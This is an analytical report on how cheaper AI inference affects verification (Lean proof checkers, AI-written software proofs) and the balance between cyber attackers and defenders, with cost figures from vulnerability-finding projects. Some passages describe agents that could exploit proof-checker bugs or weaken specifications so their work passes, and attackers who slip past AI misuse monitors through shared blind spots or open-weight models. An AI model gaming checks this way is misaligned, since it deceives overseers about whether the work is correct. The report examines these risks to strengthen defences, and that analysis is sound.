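If a verifier accepts no wrong answers (*f* = 0), every accepted answer is right, no matter how poor the model is. More attempts then raise the chance of success without adding any risk of accepting a wrong answer. If one attempt in a million succeeds, and the verifier recognises it, the developer needs about a million attempts. At $1 each, that costs about $1 million, or $77,000 after a 13-fold price cut.

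Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. Lean, for example, is a language in which people and AIs write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Each step of a proof must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems, and a small program called the kernel confirms this by applying fixed rules. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but the kernel only has to check the steps in the final version.

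In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof was 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker, con-leche, accepted the exported proof after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80.

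At an assumed price of five cents per thread-hour, the faster check costs about 17 cents and the slower one less than $2. If each line is about ten tokens long, having a model read the proof once at $1 per million tokens would cost $170, and the model could easily miss an error.

Preparing a proof for checking can take much more computing. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

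The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof as correct the day after its release, without anyone first having to understand the argument. Dozens of people had compiled the proof, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

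Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Its theorems were stated word for word as in the original, so a reader who trusted the original statements had no new ones to check. Rubinstein ran the shorter version through six kernels. The run took five hours and found no errors.

### Can the proof checker be wrong?

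A kernel is also a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Lean's developers published reports on such bugs twice in August 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs. With best-of-n, an agent making millions of attempts to satisfy a checker might come across a bug instead of a proof. But as of *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

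One defence is to use several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof gets through only if all of them accept it. Running another checker takes very little compute. Another defence is to verify the checker itself. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof.

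Even con-leche could fail because of a bug in the software that compiles and runs it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Adding a second checker works better than adding AI judges because the checkers follow exact rules and run on different software.

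### Proofs about software

Proofs can also show that a program behaves as intended for every possible input, whereas tests try only a limited number. Until recently, proofs took too much work for most developers. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). Its team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software.

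AI has made such proofs much cheaper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes coding agents writing and verifying security software, and estimates that this cut the cost of this level of assurance 20- to 40-fold. With the same reduction, seL4's proofs would have taken a quarter to a half as much effort as its design and coding.

Agents also verified xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a cost of less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented cloud machines. The agents worked for 2,153 hours, wrote 235 million tokens, and read 174 billion, nearly all of which the system had already processed and stored. These are minimum figures, because part of the record is missing.

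At the reference price, reading 174 billion tokens would cost about $174,000. If stored text cost a tenth as much, the total would be around $20,000. The subscription price may therefore be well below what another company would pay for the same tokens. Two people also wrote more than 6,000 prompts for the agents, which would take about 200 hours at two minutes per prompt.

The largest project so far covers 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of their compiled code, the form that a computer runs, and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A proof checker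 can review that much, though no person could.

Writing software proofs no longer seems to need specialised systems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents did better at these proofs than tools built for the purpose. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers guided Claude Code through a proof about a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run. They had to explain the reasoning to it in surprisingly few cases.

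The reported cost of a success can leave out the cost of failed attempts. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 at list prices on each of ten mathematical problems that its model solved. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If the model had solved one in ten of the problems it tried, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 with the failures included, though the failures would not have affected the reliability of the proofs.

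### Checking the specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. Somebody still has to judge whether the specification matches what they wanted.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example of a Lean statement that looks right but doesn't match the intended theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* can't equal *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. A short Lean version uses natural numbers instead, which in Lean include zero, so it is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Nobody could prove the faulty statement here, so someone would eventually notice the mistake.

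A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main result in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume it did.

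Software has the same problem. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. This property is essential, but a program that leaves the data unchanged also has it. A full specification would also have to cover the output's format or size.

The more new definitions a specification needs, the more work it takes to check. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which experts have examined carefully. A recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most complicated definitions.

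Proofs also don't cover the software that a program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. The inputs exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had relied on. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the proof tool also missed some defects, and the developers needed tests, trials with other systems and human review of the specifications to catch them.

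Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and its assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the examples from mathematics support their argument. AI can help by drafting specifications and trying to break them, and trying to prove a program correct often reveals cases nobody had considered.

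Letting the same agent write both the specification and the proof is risky because it can succeed by making the specification easier to meet. If a company runs many attempts and keeps whichever one passes, it will tend to select weak specifications. For the Riemann hypothesis, reviewers avoided this problem by putting the statement in a separate file and comparing the finished proof against it. A software company could likewise have people approve the specification first and then keep agents from editing it.

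This works best for properties that people can state exactly, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" or "no request without a valid password reaches the customer database". A company can then use code from a model it doesn't trust, because the checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how persuasive the model is. Nobody has defined "this agent did not mislead its operators" that exactly, so companies still have to use monitors and human judgement for it.

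## In theory, does a price cut favour the defender or the attacker?

Cheaper inference lets companies check AI systems more thoroughly, but it also lets the people trying to get past the checks do more. In simple models, an equal price cut for both sides helps defenders if extra spending lets them catch or fix nearly everything, but a large enough cut helps attackers if some attacks get past every check.

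Some attackers misuse an AI company's model, for example by wording a request for help with a weapon so that the filters miss it. Others use AI to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. The defenders build, monitor and repair these systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that no single measure can capture which side is ahead, because "ahead" could refer to how much damage attacks do, how vulnerable targets are or how difficult attacks are. An easier question is whether the number of successful attacks rises or falls when inference gets cheaper for everyone.

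### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment in the same proportion. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, then on average

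zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If each side finds 5 flaws out of 100, the attacker has almost 5 zero-days, because the two sides have rarely found the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number then falls to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when the defender has found all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because an invader can go through the gap, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

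In this model, whether a 13-fold price cut helps the defender depends on how many of the 100 flaws each side was already finding. If the cut raises that number from 5 to 65, the attacker's zero-days increase from about 5 to 23. If each side was already finding 10, the defender can now find all 100, and the attacker has no zero-days left. The cut helps the defender only if each side was already finding more than one flaw in 14.

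In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The model also leaves out the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern holds if discoveries overlap or get harder over time. Overlap helps the defender, and they thought automated tools' discoveries might overlap more than those of human experts. Such overlap seems likely when both sides use the same few AI models. The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is more doubtful, since AI also writes a lot of new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automation to favour defence decisively only if defenders could find most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

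More spending doesn't always end up helping the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a likely exception:

hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D* ÷ *A*)

Here *A* is the number of missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits. If both sides double their numbers, the number of interceptors per missile stays the same, so the number of hits doubles. Defenders could avoid this by filling the sky with interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is feasible, since the interceptors would interfere with each other.

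### Thirteen times the attempts against thirteen monitors

Suppose an attacker tries once to misuse a model, and the company's one monitor, which has a 20% miss rate, reads every transcript. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the miss rate, or 0.20. Prices then fall 13-fold, and each side spends as much as before. The attacker makes 13 attempts, while the company runs 13 monitors on every transcript and blocks anything that any of them flags.

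If the monitors' errors are unrelated, the expected number of successes falls to 13 × 0.2¹³, or about one in 100 million. But similar monitors tend to miss the same things. If 5% of attempts fall in a blind spot that all the monitors share, the expected number is 13 × 0.05 = 0.65, more than three times what it was before the price cut.

The defender gains only if extra spending reduces the miss rate by a larger factor than the increase in attempts. With 13 times as many attempts, the miss rate has to fall from 20% to below about 1.5%. A 5% blind spot makes this impossible, however many monitors the defender adds. The table shows the expected successes for different price cuts.

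| Fall in price | Unrelated errors | 1% shared blind spot | 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2-fold | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4-fold | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 13-fold | almost none | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 100-fold | almost none | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With a 5% blind spot, a small price cut helps the defender because the second and third monitors still catch a lot. After a fourfold cut, that gain is gone. The order is reversed in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, where the defender does better later because it eventually finds every flaw.

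The calculation favours the defender in two ways. It ignores false alarms, which add up when any one of 13 monitors can block a transcript. It also assumes that traffic stays the same. If customers use 13 times as much, the company can still afford only one monitor per transcript, just as each missile still faces the same number of interceptors, and the expected number of successes rises to 2.6.

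The blind spot may also grow as attackers adapt. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that attackers direct their spending at whatever defences are in place. They work on evasion if the defender is good at detection, and flood it with alerts if it is good at sorting through them. In Bono's model, the attacker's return on weakening a defence increases with the defender's spending on it.

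### Does the attacker have 13 different ideas?

Many attackers need only one success. If the 13 attempts are all different, each with a separate 5% chance of landing in the blind spot, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%, up from 20% before the price cut. If they are near copies, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance is only 5%. The price cut therefore helps such an attacker only if they use it to try new kinds of attack.

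People who write about using AI to find software flaws disagree on a similar question. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) compares security to the system behind some cryptocurrencies, in which participants who do more computing have a better chance of winning. On this view, defenders have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers do. Cheaper inference doesn't help defenders, because attackers' budgets depend on the market value of an exploit. If breaking into a system is worth $10,000, attackers can spend up to $10,000 on tokens, whatever each token costs, and the defender has to outspend them.

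The programmer antirez thinks this is the wrong analogy, because repeated runs of a model eventually explore every path through the code that it can, and after that only a more intelligent model will find more. An example antirez gives is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when several mistakes combine. A weak model, according to antirez, can't work out how they fit together, however many tokens it uses. Breunig's argument about outspending attackers allows for this, since it holds only while using more tokens keeps revealing more flaws.

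If antirez is right, cheap inference soon stops helping either side, and getting the better model first matters more. This would favour defenders with early access. A flaw that no available model can find is also hidden from attackers who rely on those models, so a shared blind spot does less harm in bug-hunting than in monitoring, where an attacker can find it by trial and error and keep using it.

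### Advantages the simple model leaves out

Defenders have to pay to check everybody, while attackers pay only for their own attempts. Someone making 100 attempts a day at $1 each spends $100, a thousandth of the cost of reading the reference workload once. If prices fall by the same proportion for both sides, that ratio doesn't change. But the company can reduce its costs by reading its model's activations, which an attacker using the model over the internet can't see. It can also test the model before release, when a failure doesn't harm customers.

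Defenders can also protect every user with a single fix. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender that repeatedly tests a system and repairs what it finds. If there are *N* possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of finding any attack that still works, then after *t* rounds

chance that any attack still works ≤ *N* × (1 − *ε*)^*t*

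With a million attacks and a 1% chance per round, this falls below 5% after about 1,700 rounds. If cheaper inference let the defender test 13 times as fast, those rounds would take about as long as 130 do now.

Good repairs can save even more. If there are 10,000 attacks and each test tries one at random, finding them all takes about 98,000 tests on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, about 520 tests are enough, a 190-fold saving with no change in price.

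These results assume that repairs work, that later updates don't undo them, and that the set of possible attacks is fixed. But companies keep giving models new tools and longer inputs, which make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can then eventually stop each attack and still be vulnerable to some attack at every moment.

Defenders also get more for their money when they share information. In Bono's model, if an attack on one system helps the defender detect attacks on all the others, having more systems to protect is no longer a disadvantage. Without sharing, as the number of systems grows, the defender's investment is spread so thinly that it hardly protects any of them. Bono argues, less formally, that organisations will share too little, because much of the benefit goes to others, and will spend too much on private defences that mainly send attackers elsewhere.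 Breunig makes a related case for open-source software, since companies that depend on the same library can all pay to secure it. But a flaw in a popular library is also worth more to attackers.

Attackers also have some advantages. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a defender has to look for every flaw, and an attacker can use any that the defender misses. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that attackers can tolerate repeated failure, and that AI lets them try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. They can therefore profit from systems that nobody bothered to attack before.

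An attacker can also avoid a company's monitors by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The miss rate is then effectively 100%, whatever the company spends. If a company closes accounts that its monitors flag, attackers who want to use its model can switch to stolen accounts, but losing accounts makes failed attempts more expensive. If each failure costs the attacker a $20 account as well as $1 of inference, a 13-fold cut in the price of inference only lowers the cost of a failed attempt from $21 to $20.08. The attacker can then afford about 5% more failed attempts, rather than 13 times as many.

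Defenders can raise these other costs deliberately. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes decoy systems that adapt to each intruder and remember what the intruder has done. The aim is to make attackers waste more effort than it takes to run the decoys.

### How quickly can people act on what AI finds?

The same paper expects AI to make flaws easy to find, while the capacity to decide which ones matter and act on them stays scarce. Majumdar and Chavan's model helps show how much this matters. They work out when it pays a defender to find flaws so quickly that attacking is no longer worthwhile. If the speed of repair is fixed and existing defences don't already deter the attacker, the condition is

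*κ* ≤ *L* × *c* ÷ (2 × *v* × *r*)

Here *κ* is the defender's cost of raising its rate of finding flaws by one unit, and *c* is the attacker's cost per unit of effort. The defender loses *L* for each day of a break-in, the attacker gains *v* a day, and *r* is the rate at which a unit of the attacker's effort finds flaws. If *κ* and *c* both fall 13-fold, the condition doesn't change. But if half of *κ* is staff time, which doesn't get cheaper, *κ* falls by only 46%. If the attacker's costs are all inference, *c* still falls 13-fold, and the condition becomes seven times harder to meet.

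The best argument that AI favours attackers concerns this kind of human work. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes it in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon reasons that attacks suit automated tools because they give a clear signal of success. That signal is a nearly perfect verifier at no extra cost, so an attacker can generate many attempts and keep whichever one works. A defender often can't tell whether an action has worked, and a bad patch can take down the live system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, a delay that would remain even if tokens were free.

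The best argument that a price cut favours defenders is that they can act before attackers do. Anthropic expects powerful models to help defenders more in the long run, because developers will use them to fix bugs before new code ships, which leaves customers with no patch to install for those bugs. Anthropic accepts that attackers could gain in the short term, and it gave selected software makers and open-source developers early access to Claude Mythos Preview to reduce that risk. Anthropic says the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

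*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a more general reason to expect such a head start. The paper is about the cost of training models, but much of its reasoning also applies to inference. Falling costs let more people reach a given capability and let the biggest spenders reach new ones first. Leading developers could use the time before others catch up to build defences.

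Pilz and colleagues also describe limits to this advantage. Leaders lose some of their lead if performance approaches a ceiling, and a developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back. In some fields, such as biotechnology, even a better model may not be enough to stop an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and it warns that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers too.

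Chismon and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because Chismon's argument is strongest for systems already in use, where repairs can cause damage, and Anthropic's for new code. Martin reported that, as of September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and attacks had not risen comparably. This is mildly encouraging, but attackers may need time to adopt the new tools, and some break-ins go undetected for a long time.

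The benefits for defenders also depend on organisations using cheaper inference to protect themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which assumes that both sides invest. A small company that rarely checks its systems and installs updates months late gets little from a price cut, but attacking it becomes cheaper.

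## What do published cost figures show about attackers and defenders?

Finding a software flaw with AI now costs attackers and defenders anywhere from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Cheaper inference has so far made flaws easier for both sides to find, but defenders miss much of the benefit because repairs haven't sped up to match. People still have to check each report, write a patch and install it. For the safeguards on AI models, researchers have measured whether extra computation helps, but they have published very little about what each side pays.

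### What does it cost to find a flaw?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which seven teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), submitting patches in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of those. In the semi-final a year earlier, they found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

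DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A successful task could be demonstrating a flaw, patching one or assessing a bug report, so one flaw could count several times. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws found. That total excludes the cost of developing the systems, for which the top three teams won $8.5 million in prizes.

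Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total, and the rest went on other computing. If tokens had cost one-thirteenth as much, the total would have fallen by only 21%.

Later searches relied more heavily on language models. State of AI quotes Anthropic's costs for two of them. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced dozens of findings, an average of less than about $830 each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, cost about $10,000. Many of the findings may be useless to attackers.

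### A scan that pays for thieves and owners

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so researchers can put a dollar value on a flaw by simulating the theft. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study for Anthropic in which AI agents looked for flaws in 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known problems. The researchers ran everything in simulators.

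One pass with GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploitable flaws, together worth $3,694. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and would have made an attacker a profit of $109.

The contracts' owners could have bought the same scan for $1.22 per contract. It could have prevented an average loss of $1.30 per contract, so it was barely worthwhile for either side. If the price fell 13-fold, an owner would pay about nine cents and an attacker's total profit would rise from $218 to about $3,400. An attacker could also break even on flaws worth $134 on average, which would make many smaller contracts worth attacking. Xiao and colleagues scanned only contracts whose tokens had at least $1,000 available for trading.

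Owners can scan a contract before it holds any money, which gives them an advantage over attackers. After launch, even a free scan may not help. When agents found flaws in two live contracts, the researchers got no reply from one developer and found no way to contact the other. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from the first flaw, but a real attacker used the second to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

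Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit also fell by 70%, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the same budget now buys about 3.4 times as many exploits. That estimate is probably too high for a broad search, because the 70% figure covers only successful attempts, and they spent almost all the money in their scan on contracts where the agent found nothing.

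They also report that the simulated money that models could steal from contracts exploited in 2025 doubled every 1.3 months. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so this rate is a poor basis for a forecast. Models have kept improving, though. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated version of the benchmark.

### What more tokens buy an attacker

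An attacker can also spend more on a single target. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how performance on cybersecurity tasks depends on the number of tokens a model may use. *More compute, more capability* reports that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could achieve an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could achieve the same rate on tasks of about 14 hours. At $1 per million tokens, these budgets would cost $2.50 and $50 per task.

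Using 20 times as many tokens therefore made it possible to do tasks seven times as long. If task length rises smoothly with the number of tokens, cutting the price per token to one-thirteenth would let someone with $2.50 attempt tasks about ten hours long.

Better models had a similar effect without any price cut. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase per year. Two newer models have since exceeded that trend. Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so a test with a small budget understates how fast the danger is growing.

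AISI also runs some models against whole simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, but no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Such an attack seems to cost hundreds of dollars. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley cites AISI's figure of about $80 for a 100-million-token run with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos cost five times as much per token, so an attempt of the same size would cost about $400 and a completed attack about $670. That is a rough estimate, because successful runs may have used fewer tokens.

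The model started with access to the simulated networks, which had no active defences. The results are therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to attack a company that was watching for intruders. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

| Work | Reported cost | Cost per success | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final | $359,000 | About $5,000 per flaw | Developing the systems, installing patches |
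| Search of OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Under $830 per finding | Checking and repairing the findings |
| Scan of smart contracts | $3,476 | $1,738 per exploitable flaw | Reaching the owner, or carrying out a real theft |
| Simulated network attack | About $400 per attempt | About $670 | Getting in, avoiding active defences |

Only the smart-contract scan gives a price for attackers and defenders doing the same job, and that price covers finding a flaw but not fixing it. The figures of $5,000 for a flaw in the DARPA contest and $670 for a network attack come from different tasks, models and dates, so they don't show that attack is seven times cheaper.

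AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This somewhat supports Dave Chismon's argument that automation suits attackers because they can easily tell when an attempt has worked. But defenders can use the same test when they look for flaws rather than install patches.

### More reports than repairs

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Some partners use Anthropic's models on their own products, and Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports what it finds to each project's maintainers. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November.

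| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reviewers had looked at only about one candidate in six. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and more than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without any outside check.

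Maintainers are patching flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reports them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches by 22 May. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even if no more arrived.

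Most reports have no patch yet, partly because many are recent. But even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some reports may not need a patch, because they are duplicates or the maintainer considers them harmless.

A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck found far fewer repairs. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total of candidate flaws had risen by nearly 12,000 since September, while the ledger had recorded only 15 more fixes.

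KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI website, explains the gap between 217 and 629. The larger figure includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whatever its status in the ledger. It is therefore the better estimate of repairs to open-source software, though it is still far below the number of reports. The article also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the public figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

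The share of reports that are useful is also disputed. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. Of these, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still to be assessed. One project may not be typical, and the two rates measure different things, since the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

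A cut in token prices makes this queue longer unless checking also gets cheaper. Suppose a candidate flaw costs $100 in tokens to find and $400 in expert time to check. If token prices fall 13-fold, the total falls only from $500 to about $408, but a finder with a fixed token budget can produce 13 times as many candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects but described the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

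Repairs seem to go faster when the finder also controls the software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's count for its own systems, which is almost 30 times the number of open-source patches. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an internal issue may be as simple as a wrong setting. KIberblick runs a small search of open-source software and checks each finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. This suggests that a finder with a limited budget may do more good by checking its reports than by sending more of them.

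### How many flaws do attackers use?

The public catalogue of software flaws, whose entries are known as CVEs, is growing very quickly. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. The second tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searches.

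Some of the growth has other causes. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks the use of software flaws, notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Epoch AI reduced this problem by counting only serious flaws reported by 21 established organisations, such as Microsoft and Google. In June 2026, these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in any month before Mythos Preview was announced. Greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of that rise.

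According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The total number of flaws has doubled, so at that rate the number exploited would have risen from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026.

Even that calculation is unreliable. Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, largely because the change in who can issue CVE numbers inflated only the count of published flaws. The lists of exploited flaws also vary with who is monitoring the attacks. In November 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use eight flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that none of the system's flaws appeared on the US government's list.

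A low rate of exploitation also doesn't show that finding the unexploited flaws was pointless. VulnCheck counts two exploited flaws among the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. Attackers may have ignored the rest because they were harmless, in which case finding them achieved little. But the rate could also be low because users installed patches before anyone could attack, which would be a success.

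Defenders could save a lot of work by predicting which flaws attackers will use. In the Microsoft study *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that exploitation concentrates in a small group of high-impact flaws. Having a model assess 100,000 CVEs at ten cents each would cost $10,000. If it could pick the right 5%, a company's engineers would have 95,000 fewer flaws to consider, so whether models can predict exploitation well enough matters far more than the $10,000 cost.

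### Which comes first, the attack or the patch?

Most flaws that attackers exploit have been public for a long time. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws on the US government's list. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days. Exploitation was confirmed on or before the day of publication for 12.9% of the flaws, and more than a year after publication for 46.9%.

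These delays probably overstate how long attackers take. Heaton measured the time until a flaw joined the list, which can be well after the first attack. The list also began only in 2021 and included many older flaws. Even so, the long delays are a reason for caution about the 1.4% figure. If almost half of exploited flaws take more than a year to join the list, many of those published in 2026 are not on it yet.

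Companies are also slow to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) summarises a report by the credit-rating firm Moody's, which found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that between 86% and 97% of unrepaired serious flaws at 1,293 firms were over 90 days old. This second figure exaggerates the typical delay because it counts only flaws that companies had not fixed.

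About 30% of the flaws in Heaton's data were confirmed as exploited within 30 days. At the patching speed Moody's found, more than half of the affected systems would still have been open to attack at that point. Attackers need only some of their targets to patch late, so the medians of 87 and 272 days don't show that systems are usually patched before they are attacked.

Attacks can also begin much sooner than the median. After VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November, it put vulnerable copies of the system online as decoys. The first attacks arrived the next day, and more than 1,000 came from 12 internet addresses over 23 days. Baines doesn't establish how much of this involved AI, but when attacks start within a day, a defender who takes three months to respond could be exposed for nearly all of that time.

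Microsoft broke its own record for patches in three consecutive monthly updates, and fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October. These releases are good evidence that AI helps a large company find and repair flaws in its own products, but they also give every customer more updates to test and install. If customers fall further behind as a result, attackers can study the patches to find flaws that those customers haven't fixed yet.

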